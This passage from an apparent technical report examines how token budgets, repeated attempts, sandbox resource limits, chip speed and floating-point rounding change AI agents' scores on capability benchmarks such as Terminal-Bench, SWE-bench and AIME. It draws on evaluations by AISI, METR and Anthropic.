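At 10 million tokens the curves are only about 4 points apart, and AISI made too few attempts to measure success rates that precisely. So an evaluator could easily find that both curves fit the data and not know whether the score at 1.25 billion tokens would be 55 or 78 percent. These two curves are also not the only candidates. In a review of ways to measure agents' ability, METR (2026) lists log-linear growth and power laws as common patterns, and adds that there may be no consistent relationship.

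Jorgensen and colleagues argue that the rule makes more sense task by task. On a single task, the chance of success follows an S-curve, with most of the rise in a fairly narrow range of budgets. That range differs from task to task. If the ranges are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget brings the same number of new tasks within reach, and the average success rate over all tasks is a straight line on that scale.

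So the straight line depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model. It continues only while the benchmark has tasks that need the next larger budget and the model can do them. Data from older models help little in predicting whether the model can do them, since Jorgensen and colleagues find that it is hard to predict which new tasks new models will solve.

### Learning from unfinished runs

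If an evaluator stops a run at 1 million tokens, a failure shows only that the model would have needed more than 1 million. Statisticians call this a censored observation. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), the evaluator sees when each run ended and whether the agent had finished. From such data, the paper's method calculates an upper bound on the time an agent will need for a new task, while keeping the average cost of the extra running time within a budget.

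The method assumes that C does not depend on T once the evaluator accounts for the task's known features and how long the user had already run it. Stopping every run at a cap chosen in advance satisfies this assumption. Reading the transcripts and stopping the runs that look hopeless may violate it, because those runs probably have the largest T. No statistical correction can supply observations from beyond the longest run, so a forecast for that region has to assume a shape for the curve.

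Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models with only 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens. Together, those runs use at most 20 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the limit for the full evaluation. But knowing which of two models is better is much easier than knowing how well either would do at 50 million tokens, and the researchers conclude that evaluators will have to keep increasing the budget for single long runs.

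Even the ranking of systems can change at a larger budget if they use their tokens differently. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several strategies on 15 hard programming tasks, all with Anthropic's Sonnet 4. At 1,000 tokens, taking the best of several independent answers solved 80 percent of the tasks, and a single agent that revised its work after feedback solved 58 percent. With larger budgets, independent answers levelled off at 87 percent (13 of the 15 tasks), while the agent reached at least 97.8 percent by 20,000 tokens. An evaluator who had only the 1,000-token results would have chosen the worse strategy for larger budgets. The sample is small, but the reversal is much larger than the variation of about 3 points between repeated runs.

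An evaluator can also choose a formula that already assumes the answer they want to find out. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula that predicts the performance of AI research agents from the number of agents and the hours they work. It used runs with one, two, four and eight agents over 72 hours, to see whether it could predict the results of other combinations without running them. It required the formula to approach a perfect score as either the hours or the number of agents grows without limit. That may be harmless for a forecast close to the tested range, but such a formula cannot predict that the agents will level off at 70 percent, however long they work.

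### Many attempts at the same task

Repeated attempts have an exact formula. If a model has probability p of succeeding in one attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2 percent and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is 87 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. A model that looks nearly harmless in a single attempt would probably succeed for someone who can make a hundred.

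However, evaluators usually report an average over many tasks, and the same average can have very different consequences. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 percent of all attempts:

- If every task has a 2 percent chance, the expected share of tasks solved within 100 attempts is 87 percent.
- If half the tasks have a 4 percent chance and the rest have none, the share is 49 percent.
- If the model always solves 2 percent of the tasks and never solves the others, the share stays at 2 percent.

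The correct procedure is to apply the formula to each task and then average the results. Applying it to the average success rate gives the highest possible answer, which is correct only if all tasks are equally hard for the model.

Old results from AlphaCode, a programming system, show how large the extrapolation error can be. According to a paper by Kapoor and colleagues, quoted by METR, AlphaCode's accuracy rose from near zero to over 15 percent with 1,000 attempts and over 30 percent with a million. If every problem had the same chance of being solved, 15 percent after 1,000 attempts would imply a success rate of about 0.016 percent per attempt, and a million attempts would solve practically every problem. The problems must therefore have differed enormously in difficulty, and many were probably too hard for AlphaCode to solve.

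*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Brown and colleagues, found a more regular pattern. The share of problems solved by at least one answer kept growing as the number of answers rose over four orders of magnitude, often linearly with the logarithm of that number. A mixture of easy and hard problems can produce this linear trend, as it does for long runs. The results also depend on recognising the right answer. Where no program could check the answers, common selection methods such as majority voting stopped improving after several hundred answers.

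To find out whether a model is unlikely to complete a task or cannot do it at all, an evaluator has to repeat that task many times, not add more tasks. AISI's usual five attempts are too few, since a model with a 2 percent chance of success fails all five about 90 percent of the time. It takes 149 failures in a row to rule out a 2 percent chance with 95 percent confidence. AISI has proposed choosing the number of repeats during the test, with more runs where the result is still uncertain and fewer where it is already precise. This saves money on measuring p, but the formula also requires attempts to be independent, and a real attacker's may not be, because a failed break-in may alert the defenders before the next one.

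*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) studied behaviour too rare to show up in an ordinary test. For each of many prompts, the researchers estimated the probability that the model would respond in a particular undesirable way, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probabilities in the sample grew predictably with the number of prompts, which allowed forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. This is a better basis for extrapolation than an average, because the forecast rests on the prompts most likely to produce the behaviour. But the method extrapolates only over the number of prompts a model receives, so it does not predict what an agent would do with a hundred times as many tokens for one task.

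For tasks with graded scores, *When Agents Slow Down* derives a rule that holds for any continuous score distribution. Among n + m independent attempts of the same kind, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the n attempts beats the best of the m with probability n/(n + m). Every tenfold increase in the number of attempts therefore adds exactly 400 Elo points.

In long sessions, the agents' early gains often exceeded this rate before they slowed, so projecting those gains forward would have overestimated later progress. Restarting can restore the 400-point rate if each session is long enough. On one packing puzzle, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens rated 264 points above a single long session, enough to produce the better solution about 82 percent of the time, and 355 points above ten short sessions. The rule does not measure how much better the winning solution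 is, so an evaluator cannot use it to predict when a score will cross a danger threshold.

### Time horizons at different budgets

Time horizons also change with the budget, although they look less dependent on a particular test than percentages do because they are stated in human working time. AISI estimates them for its hacking tasks at an 80 percent success rate. When the budget rose twentyfold, from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon at the frontier rose about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14, and that of one recent model rose about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

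The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI previously estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024 and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It now reports that the trend over the past year is about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Dividing the 4.7-month doubling time by 1.6 does not give the doubling time at the larger budget, because the 60 percent compares two budgets over the past year only, and the 4.7 months covers a longer period. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times for the past year as 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million. Progress had therefore already sped up at the small budget, and the division would give about 89 days, roughly twice the doubling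 time measured at 50 million tokens. Correcting the 4.7 months would require results at 50 million tokens for the older models, which probably gain less from the extra budget.

The estimates at 50 million tokens also have a statistical weakness. To calculate a horizon, AISI fits a logistic curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 80 percent. This works well only if the model often fails some of the tasks. METR quotes AISI as saying that it keeps the smaller cap because success rates are too high to calculate a horizon without it. The 14-hour estimate may therefore depend heavily on a few long tasks or on the assumed shape of the curve, and the 2-hour horizon is probably better measured.

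For its own horizon estimates, METR instead set token limits high enough for models' success rates to plateau, according to the 2025 paper that introduced the estimates. If the plateau is real, a larger budget should not change the horizon, and METR's later retest of one model on software tasks with 32 million tokens agreed with this. But the plateau has to be checked again for each generation of models, and METR also notes in its review that a score may never plateau.

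Reporting horizons can reveal new abilities sooner than waiting for a model to pass one particular hard task. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated how late evaluators with limited budgets would notice such abilities. The usual approach led to substantial delays, which METR's logistic method reduced. A logistic fit can use results from shorter tasks to estimate success on longer ones, but it cannot correct for a token cap that made the model fail those longer tasks.

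Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that longer tasks take more work, for people as for models, so a longer horizon at a larger budget does not necessarily mean that the model solves problems by brute force. Over some range, a model's cost stays at a constant fraction of what a human would cost. Beyond that range, further improvement takes more and more computation. If the horizon grows in proportion to the budget, an evaluator has some reason to think that the old cap was stopping the model before it could finish ordinary work, and can expect the growth to slow once the model reaches its own limits.

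### How many tokens does an hour of human work take?

If evaluators knew how many tokens a task of a given length requires, they could choose a sufficient budget before the test. AISI compared 211 software tasks from METR with 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task, it took the fewest tokens with which any tested model had succeeded and plotted them against the time a skilled human would need. The token count grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI's rough guide is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions.

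If tokens grow as human time to the power 1.0, an hour-long task needs 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. But AISI's round figures imply about 1,000 times as many, which would require an exponent of about 1.7. AISI does not state which quantity the exponent applies to, and it describes the full analysis as forthcoming.

The exponent may run the other way, with human time growing as tokens to the power 0.7 to 1.0. Tokens would then grow as human time to the power 1.0 to 1.4. Starting from 5,000 tokens for a one-minute task, the most favourable exponent in each direction gives:

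| Relationship | One hour | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens grow as time to the power 1.0 | 300,000 | 12 million |
| Time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 | 1.7 million | 340 million |
| AISI's round figures | millions | billions |

The reversed reading comes much closer, though it still falls short for a week, and other evidence also favours it. *Think Fast* (2026) studied how models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and compared time horizons with the number of reasoning tokens that problems of the same difficulty require. Human time grew as tokens to the power 0.85, so ten times the human time corresponded to about 15 times the tokens. AISI's horizon estimates also favour the reversed reading. If the budget were the only limit, a twentyfold increase should raise the horizon at least eightfold on the reversed reading and at least twentyfold on the other. The actual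 rise was about sevenfold.

However, AISI plots tokens on the vertical axis and says that compute scales in proportion to human time, which would normally mean that the exponent applies to tokens. The reversed reading is still more likely to be right, but only AISI's full analysis can settle the question.

The estimated budget depends on which quantity the exponent applies to. Models needed 30 million tokens for The Last Ones. For a task that takes humans eight times as long, an exponent of 0.7 would suggest a budget of about 130 million tokens if tokens scale as human time to that power, but about 585 million if human time scales as tokens to that power.

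Both estimates may be too low, because a long task appears in the plot only if some model solved it within the cap, so tasks that would have needed more tokens are missing. The data also vary widely around the trend. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) plotted 3,840 attempts at 50 mathematical programming problems against the times of the five fastest human solvers. Models generally used more tokens and failed more often on problems that took people longer, but no single power law described all the attempts. The relation is useful for rejecting a budget that is obviously too small, but much less reliable for deciding that a budget is large enough.

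Epoch AI's MirrorCode offers a rough check at a much larger budget. A model used up to a billion tokens, 20 times AISI's cap of 50 million, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks, according to AISI. If another twentyfold increase in tokens again raised the horizon sevenfold, it would go from 14 hours to 98, or about two and a half working weeks. The agreement is encouraging but could be a coincidence, since MirrorCode tests software engineering and partial progress on it is not equivalent to an 80 percent success rate.

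### Trading training for inference

A developer can make a model more capable by using more compute to train it, and a user can do the same by using more to run it. Knowing how much inference compute can substitute for a given amount of training compute would help predict whether a large inference budget can bring a model trained with little compute up to the level of one trained with much more. This matters for proposals to regulate models by their training compute, because a model below the legal threshold might match one above it by using more compute at inference.

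*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to reach the same score. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the group with more training compute reached 70 percent with 111,300 tokens, while the group with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million.

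These figures give a lower rate than the 1.4 orders of magnitude he reports, which would be a factor of 25. Dividing 1.6 million by 111,300 gives a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Both rates fall within the range of 1 to 2 orders that he cites from earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson.

Tokens are also an imperfect measure of computation because a smaller model needs fewer operations per token. If the number of active parameters grew with the square root of training compute, as older rules for efficient training suggest, the smaller models would need about a third as many operations per token. The factor of 14.4 in tokens would then be about 4.5 in computation, or 0.66 orders of magnitude. Developers no longer follow those rules closely, so this only indicates how much the rate could change.

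The rate also varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much computation to train. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model gained more from extra tokens on harder benchmarks, which matter most for dangerous capabilities.

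At some point, more inference can no longer substitute for training. Scores in his data level off after a certain number of tokens, at a higher level for models with more training. He uses this to answer the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that inference could make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations as capable as one trained with 10²⁷. If replacing each order of magnitude of training takes 1.16 orders of magnitude of inference, closing that gap would take about 3,000 times as many tokens. At 1.4 orders, it would take about 16,000 times as many. The data show no sign that a model could keep improving over such a range. But scores have generally peaked at higher token counts in newer models, so a limit measured on this year's models may be too low for next year's.

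## Does the computer an agent works on change its score?

A coding agent installs software, compiles programs and runs tests in its sandbox. Evaluators often run many sandboxes on one machine, each with a limited share of the memory and processor time. If these limits make the agent's commands crash, extra tokens do not help it.

### How a sandbox enforces its limits

A sandbox is often a container, an isolated environment that shares a machine with other containers. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, has two settings for each resource. Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* defines the request as the amount the system guarantees to the container and the limit as the most the container may use. A container can use more than its request, up to its limit, when the machine has resources free.

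A container that reaches its processor limit only runs more slowly. When a container goes over its memory limit, the operating system may kill one of its processes, though not always immediately. If it kills the main process, the whole container stops.

Coding agents are prone to hitting memory limits because they use memory so unevenly. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of a coding agent with no limits. The agent software used about 185 megabytes, but commands such as test suites pushed memory use to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, typically for a second or two. The most extreme run peaked at 4,060 megabytes but averaged 264. A 2-gigabyte limit could have killed that run for exceeding it for a few seconds. Guaranteeing the run 4 gigabytes would have left more than 90 percent of that memory unused on average.

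### One model under six resource settings

Anthropic ran into this problem with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a release of the command-line benchmark that AISI also used. Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6 percent of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) explains that the company had set the guaranteed amount and the limit to the same value, so a brief spike in resource use could kill a container. The leaderboard's sandbox provider tolerated such spikes.

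Anthropic measured the effect by running the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest limited each container to the memory and processor time the benchmark specifies for the task, and the loosest set no limit.

| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × specification | 5.8% | – |
| 3 × specification | 2.1% | about +2 points (p = 0.40) |
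| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Giving the agent up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score rose by only about 2, which could easily be chance. Anthropic says it saw in the runs that most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. The totals alone don't show this, because the score would also have risen by about 2 points if about half of the rescued attempts had succeeded.

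When the cap was removed entirely instead of set at three times the specification, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had succeeded, fewer crashes would explain only 1.6 points of that rise. The other two points or so must come from attempts that would otherwise have run to the end and failed, so the extra memory and processor time made some tasks solvable. The evidence for this rise is weaker than for the total rise of 6 points, because Anthropic reports a significance test only for the total.

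In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing large Python libraries for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that happen to use less memory, and could reverse the ranking of two models that use different methods.

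Anthropic recommends guaranteeing the specified resources and killing a container only when it reaches a higher cap, which for this benchmark would be three times the specification. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.6 used exactly these settings. The rule makes sense for ranking models under equal conditions, but a dangerous-capability evaluation that followed it would miss the further gain from removing the cap, which an attacker with a larger machine would get.

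### How far the memory result extends

Memory mattered less on SWE-bench, the set of software repair problems. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory sizes. Scores rose with every increase, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. We would expect a smaller effect because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources.

Anthropic ran both experiments on its own models. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, though its size varied, and Anthropic says it has not rigorously tested other models. It also had a stake in the result, since strict limits had been lowering its scores.

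Buchanan and colleagues, at Stanford and Cornell, provide some independent evidence. They audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found environment problems, such as too little memory or time, in eight. In the corrected version, 2.1, they raised the limits that had been too tight, generally to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grading program need. Most of the affected tasks also changed in other ways, but three changed only in their time or memory limits. Average success rates across the tested agents on these three rose from 75.0 to 86.7 percent, from 15.0 to 18.3 percent and from 8.3 to 10.0 percent. Across all 89 tasks, these gains add only about 0.2 points to the benchmark score, which fits the small effect of modest headroom in Anthropic's experiment.

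The 1.5 rule guarantees enough memory for the reference solution, but an agent may choose a valid approach that needs several times more, as bn-fit-modify shows.

More processors can make a memory problem worse. On a task that involves building an image-recognition program, the build started one parallel job for each processor core it detected, and together the jobs ran out of memory. The Chinese developer Z.ai fixed this by hiding some of the cores. According to Buchanan and colleagues, Z.ai reported that its environment fixes raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from 52.4 to 57.9 percent, although those fixes also included installing missing software.

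### Time limits and chip speed

Many agent tests limit time instead of tokens. The number of tokens the model can then write is

tokens available = serving speed × (time limit − time spent on tool calls)

Serving speed depends on the chips that run the model, and tool-call time depends on the work computer. For one user, Llama 3.1 70B can generate at most 69 tokens per second on an H200, as calculated earlier, and about 48 on an H100. Suppose a task requires 24,000 tokens and has a 10-minute limit, the same limit as the shortest Terminal-Bench tasks. If tool calls take 35 percent of that time, about the average share that Zheng and colleagues measured for one of their two models, 390 seconds remain for generating tokens.

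- On the H200, the model can write about 26,900 tokens and finishes after 9.3 minutes.
- On the H100, it can write about 18,700 tokens and runs out of time with a fifth of the work left. It would have needed 11.8 minutes.

The model and its answers are the same in both cases, but one run counts as a success and the other as a failure. A slow work computer can also cause a failure. If a tight processor limit stretched the tool calls to 5 minutes, the H200 would have time for only 20,700 tokens, and that run would fail too.

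Buchanan and colleagues report that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. The share ranged from 18 percent in Google's scaffold to 68 percent in Anthropic's. Some of these attempts might still have failed with more time, since an agent that is stuck also runs out of time. To test whether more time helps, they gave a smaller group of agents up to 32 times the standard limit.

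The extra time removed most of the difference between scaffolds. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, than in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold made for the benchmark. With 32 times as long, that gap closed, and for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini it shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mostly made the models slower rather than less capable, which an evaluator might have missed from the standard scores alone. Some tasks remained unsolved even with the extra time, although few attempts still timed out.

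This experiment changed the time limit, not the chips, but it also indicates how much scores could rise with faster chips. If tool calls take a fixed time, an agent can generate at least as many tokens with 32 times the time limit as with 32 times the serving speed. The gain from the longer limit is therefore roughly the most that chips 32 times as fast could add on these tasks, and the speedup from one generation of chips to the next is much smaller than that.

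Serving speed can also change without the evaluator knowing. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because its online service slows down when busy, but did not measure the effect. A developer can set aside chips for its own tests, which outside evaluators cannot easily do.

### Tasks that do not wait for the model

In the tests above, nothing changes while the model is thinking, so a slow model loses only time. In a video game or a live control system, the situation may change before the model's action arrives. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) defines tasks of this kind, including high-frequency trading and a fighting game, in which the reward depends on both the decision and the delay before it.

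*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) measured the effect of delay by slowing down the task. Aggarwal and Welleck had coding agents build 100 small visual games, such as one in which the player types a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The model sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. Slowing a game 16-fold gives the model 16 times as long to respond before the game changes, which has much the same effect as running the model 16 times faster. The table shows the share of games that GPT-6 Astra won at its highest reasoning setting.

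| Speed of the game | Games won |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

Longer reasoning substantially improved Astra's win rate only when the game was paused to give the model time to reason. At normal speed, Astra won 8 percent of games at its low reasoning setting and 9 percent at its highest. With the game paused, it won 58 percent at the low setting and 75 percent at the highest.

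Better chips would bring only a small part of this gain. By Epoch AI's rule that a conventional model's speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth, running four times faster would take 64 times the bandwidth. Even with the game slowed fourfold, Astra won only eight more games out of 100, which could partly be chance. Speed also may not be the whole problem, because Astra did worse with the game slowed 64-fold than with it paused. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that developers train agents on tasks where nothing changes while they think, and proposes training them under time pressure.

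Agents can also work around their slowness. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code, it won 31 percent of the games at normal speed, up from 9 percent. On the moving keyboard, it wrote a program that found each key in the image and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. The program ran on the work computer, so the speed of the model's own chips mattered much less. A test that forbids code may therefore greatly underestimate what a slow model can do in real time.

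### Eight hours per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench originally let each task's contributor set its limits, based on their own use of resources. Some entrants did not keep to these limits. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) records that the organisers asked one agent's makers to resubmit their scores with the correct time limits.

Terminal-Bench's organisers followed Anthropic's method for version 4.0, released in August 2026. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processors than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the most advanced models rarely or never reach. The model in the worked example above would finish easily on either chip. Most of the remaining errors occur because a model refuses a task or exceeds the maximum length of a single output.

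Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks under the new limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens for the whole benchmark, while the stronger Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. A limit that looks generous for today's leading models can hold back a slower or wordier one, so the organisers will have to check the limits again as models change. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration, so it is not an independent test of the method. Comparing scores from before and after the change does not isolate the effect of the new limits, because the same release removed 8 tasks and repaired 19.

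Terminal-Bench now treats any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, which requires everyone to run their agents again. A separate series of challenges from Terminal-Bench (2026) has no limits on time, memory or processors. Agents sometimes wasted time in these challenges by starting a full set of tests that took over 20 minutes when a few targeted ones would have been enough.

### How these effects compare with chance

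*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. The study tested three models in two scaffolds on the 500 problems of SWE-Bench Verified, with ten runs of each configuration and 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. The variation persisted even when the models always chose the most likely token. Runs usually diverged within the first 1 percent of their length, and a small difference in wording could lead to a different first command and eventually a different solution.

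Results on a single task can vary far more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports that one agent's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 across three runs of the same task from an identical starting state.

With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each system to detect a difference of 2 points reliably, and 36 runs to detect 1 point. Smaller benchmarks need more runs, because each task counts for more. If the variation between runs grows as the square root of the number of tasks shrinks, the standard deviation would be about 3.6 points on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.2 points on Anthropic's 227 SWE-bench problems. The same calculation then gives:

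| Effect in Anthropic's experiments | Runs needed per setting |
|---|---|
| 6 points, strictest limit to no cap | 6 |
| 2 points, strictest limit to three times the specification | 50 |
| 1.54 points, five times the memory on SWE-bench | 33 |

These estimates are rough because the variation also depends on the model and the tasks. But they suggest that Anthropic's ten runs on SWE-bench were too few to establish a gain of 1.54 points on their own, although the steady rise across memory sizes makes a real effect more likely. They also weaken the claim that tripling the resources leaves scores unchanged, because with fewer than about 50 runs, a real gain of 2 points would often look like chance. Evaluators who run too few tests can therefore wrongly conclude that a resource limit does not affect scores.

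The 20-point gap between scaffolds and the 39-point gain from slowing the games by a factor of 16 are far larger than ordinary variation. Much of what Anthropic calls "infrastructure noise", the effect of resource limits, is a systematic underestimate. An agent that always starts by installing a library too large for its sandbox will fail every time, so more runs would only make the evaluator more confident in a score that is too low.

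## Does the same model score differently on different chips?

A model with the same parameters can give different answers on different chips because of rounding. A chip stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order in which it adds the numbers.

### Why the order of addition matters

Models commonly run in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The exact sum is 1.0043, but BF16 gives two different results:

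- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the chip rounds it up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which the chip rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which it also rounds down to 1.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with much smaller gaps, both orders give the same result.

A language model calculates many long sums. A chip speeds this up by splitting a sum among its cores and adding the partial results. The split depends on the chip model, the number of chips sharing the work, and the batch, which is the group of requests processed together. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, used software to search for the fastest settings for nine typical matrix multiplications on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The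 software chose the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of the nine multiplications. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, ran a calculation whose exact result is 1 and got 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

Answers can also vary on a single chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this variation in text generation to changes in batch size. A busy server groups more requests together and may then split the sums differently, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. The paper rejects the common explanation that the chip's cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives exactly the same result every time.

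### From a rounding error to a different answer

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely one, which should remove all randomness, but a rounding error can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent in one run, but gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent in another. Because the two runs chose different tokens, they then continued from different text.

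Cooper and colleagues estimate how often this happens. Let g be the difference between the natural logarithms of the two highest probabilities, and Δ the amount by which g changes from one chip to another. Only half of the shifts go in the direction that could swap the two tokens, so

chance that a token changes: p = ½ × P(g < |Δ|)

chance that an answer of L tokens changes: 1 − (1 − p)^L

In BF16, Δ is typically about 0.063, and g is smaller than Δ at roughly 0.6 percent of tokens. This makes p about 0.3 percent.

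| Length of answer | Chance that it changes |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.3% |
| 100 tokens | 27% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96% |

These figures are rough because the method's predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates. In the tests, between 31 and 100 percent of answers differed between at least two of the three GPUs, depending on the model and benchmark. Many of those answers may have reached the same result in different words.

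### A spread of nine points on a mathematics test

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these changes affect scores. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, combining two GPU models, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They repeated the tests in BF16, FP32 and FP16, another 16-bit format with smaller rounding errors than BF16. Each score came from a single greedy run.

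The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME 2024 is a 30-problem mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 |
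| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 |

Each AIME problem is worth 3.33 points, so the largest spread, 9.15 points, is about 2.7 problems. That is as much as we would expect from luck if the model had a 50 percent chance on every problem. Two evaluators who ran this model once each, on different machines, could easily get scores that differ by three or four problems.

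### Why another comparison found about half a percent

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects when they ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. The standard deviation of accuracy, as a percentage of average accuracy, was 0.48 percent across three GPU models, 0.61 percent across batch sizes and 0.52 percent across numerical formats. If the model's accuracy was around 67 percent, the standard deviation across GPUs would be about 0.3 percentage points.

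Test size explains part of the difference, because random errors partly cancel out over many questions. The full MMLU has more than 15,000 questions, but the accuracy differences that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report are mostly multiples of 0.35 points, which suggests they used only about 285. If those questions were as unstable as the AIME problems, the spread would be 9.15 × √(30/285), or about 3 points, which is ten times the actual spread.

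Answer length probably explains most of the remaining difference. On MMLU, the researchers read the model's choice from the probabilities of a single token, so only one token could change. The reasoning models in the other study could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem.

Averaging over repeated attempts shrinks the spread even on long answers. Yuan and colleagues also tested the models with sampling, where the model chooses each token at random according to its probability, and averaged the scores of 64 answers to each AIME problem. For the model with the 9.15-point spread, the standard deviation fell to 0.37 points.

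### Whether rounding can hide an ability

Rounding could hide an ability from an evaluator who samples repeatedly only if it consistently made wrong answers more likely. There is no reason to expect this of ordinary rounding errors, and the averaged results show no sign of it. If some configurations had been consistently worse, the gap would have remained after averaging 64 answers. The spread after averaging was 0.74 points in FP32, twice as large as in BF16, even though FP32 rounds less, so the remaining differences are probably due to chance in sampling.

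Those averaged runs varied the batch size and the number of GPUs, but not the GPU model. The evidence on GPU models is less direct. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) ran prompts 50 times on three NVIDIA GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910, and found that token probabilities varied by about the same amount on all four. None of these chips is likely to be much noisier than the others, but this result doesn't show whether they differ in accuracy.

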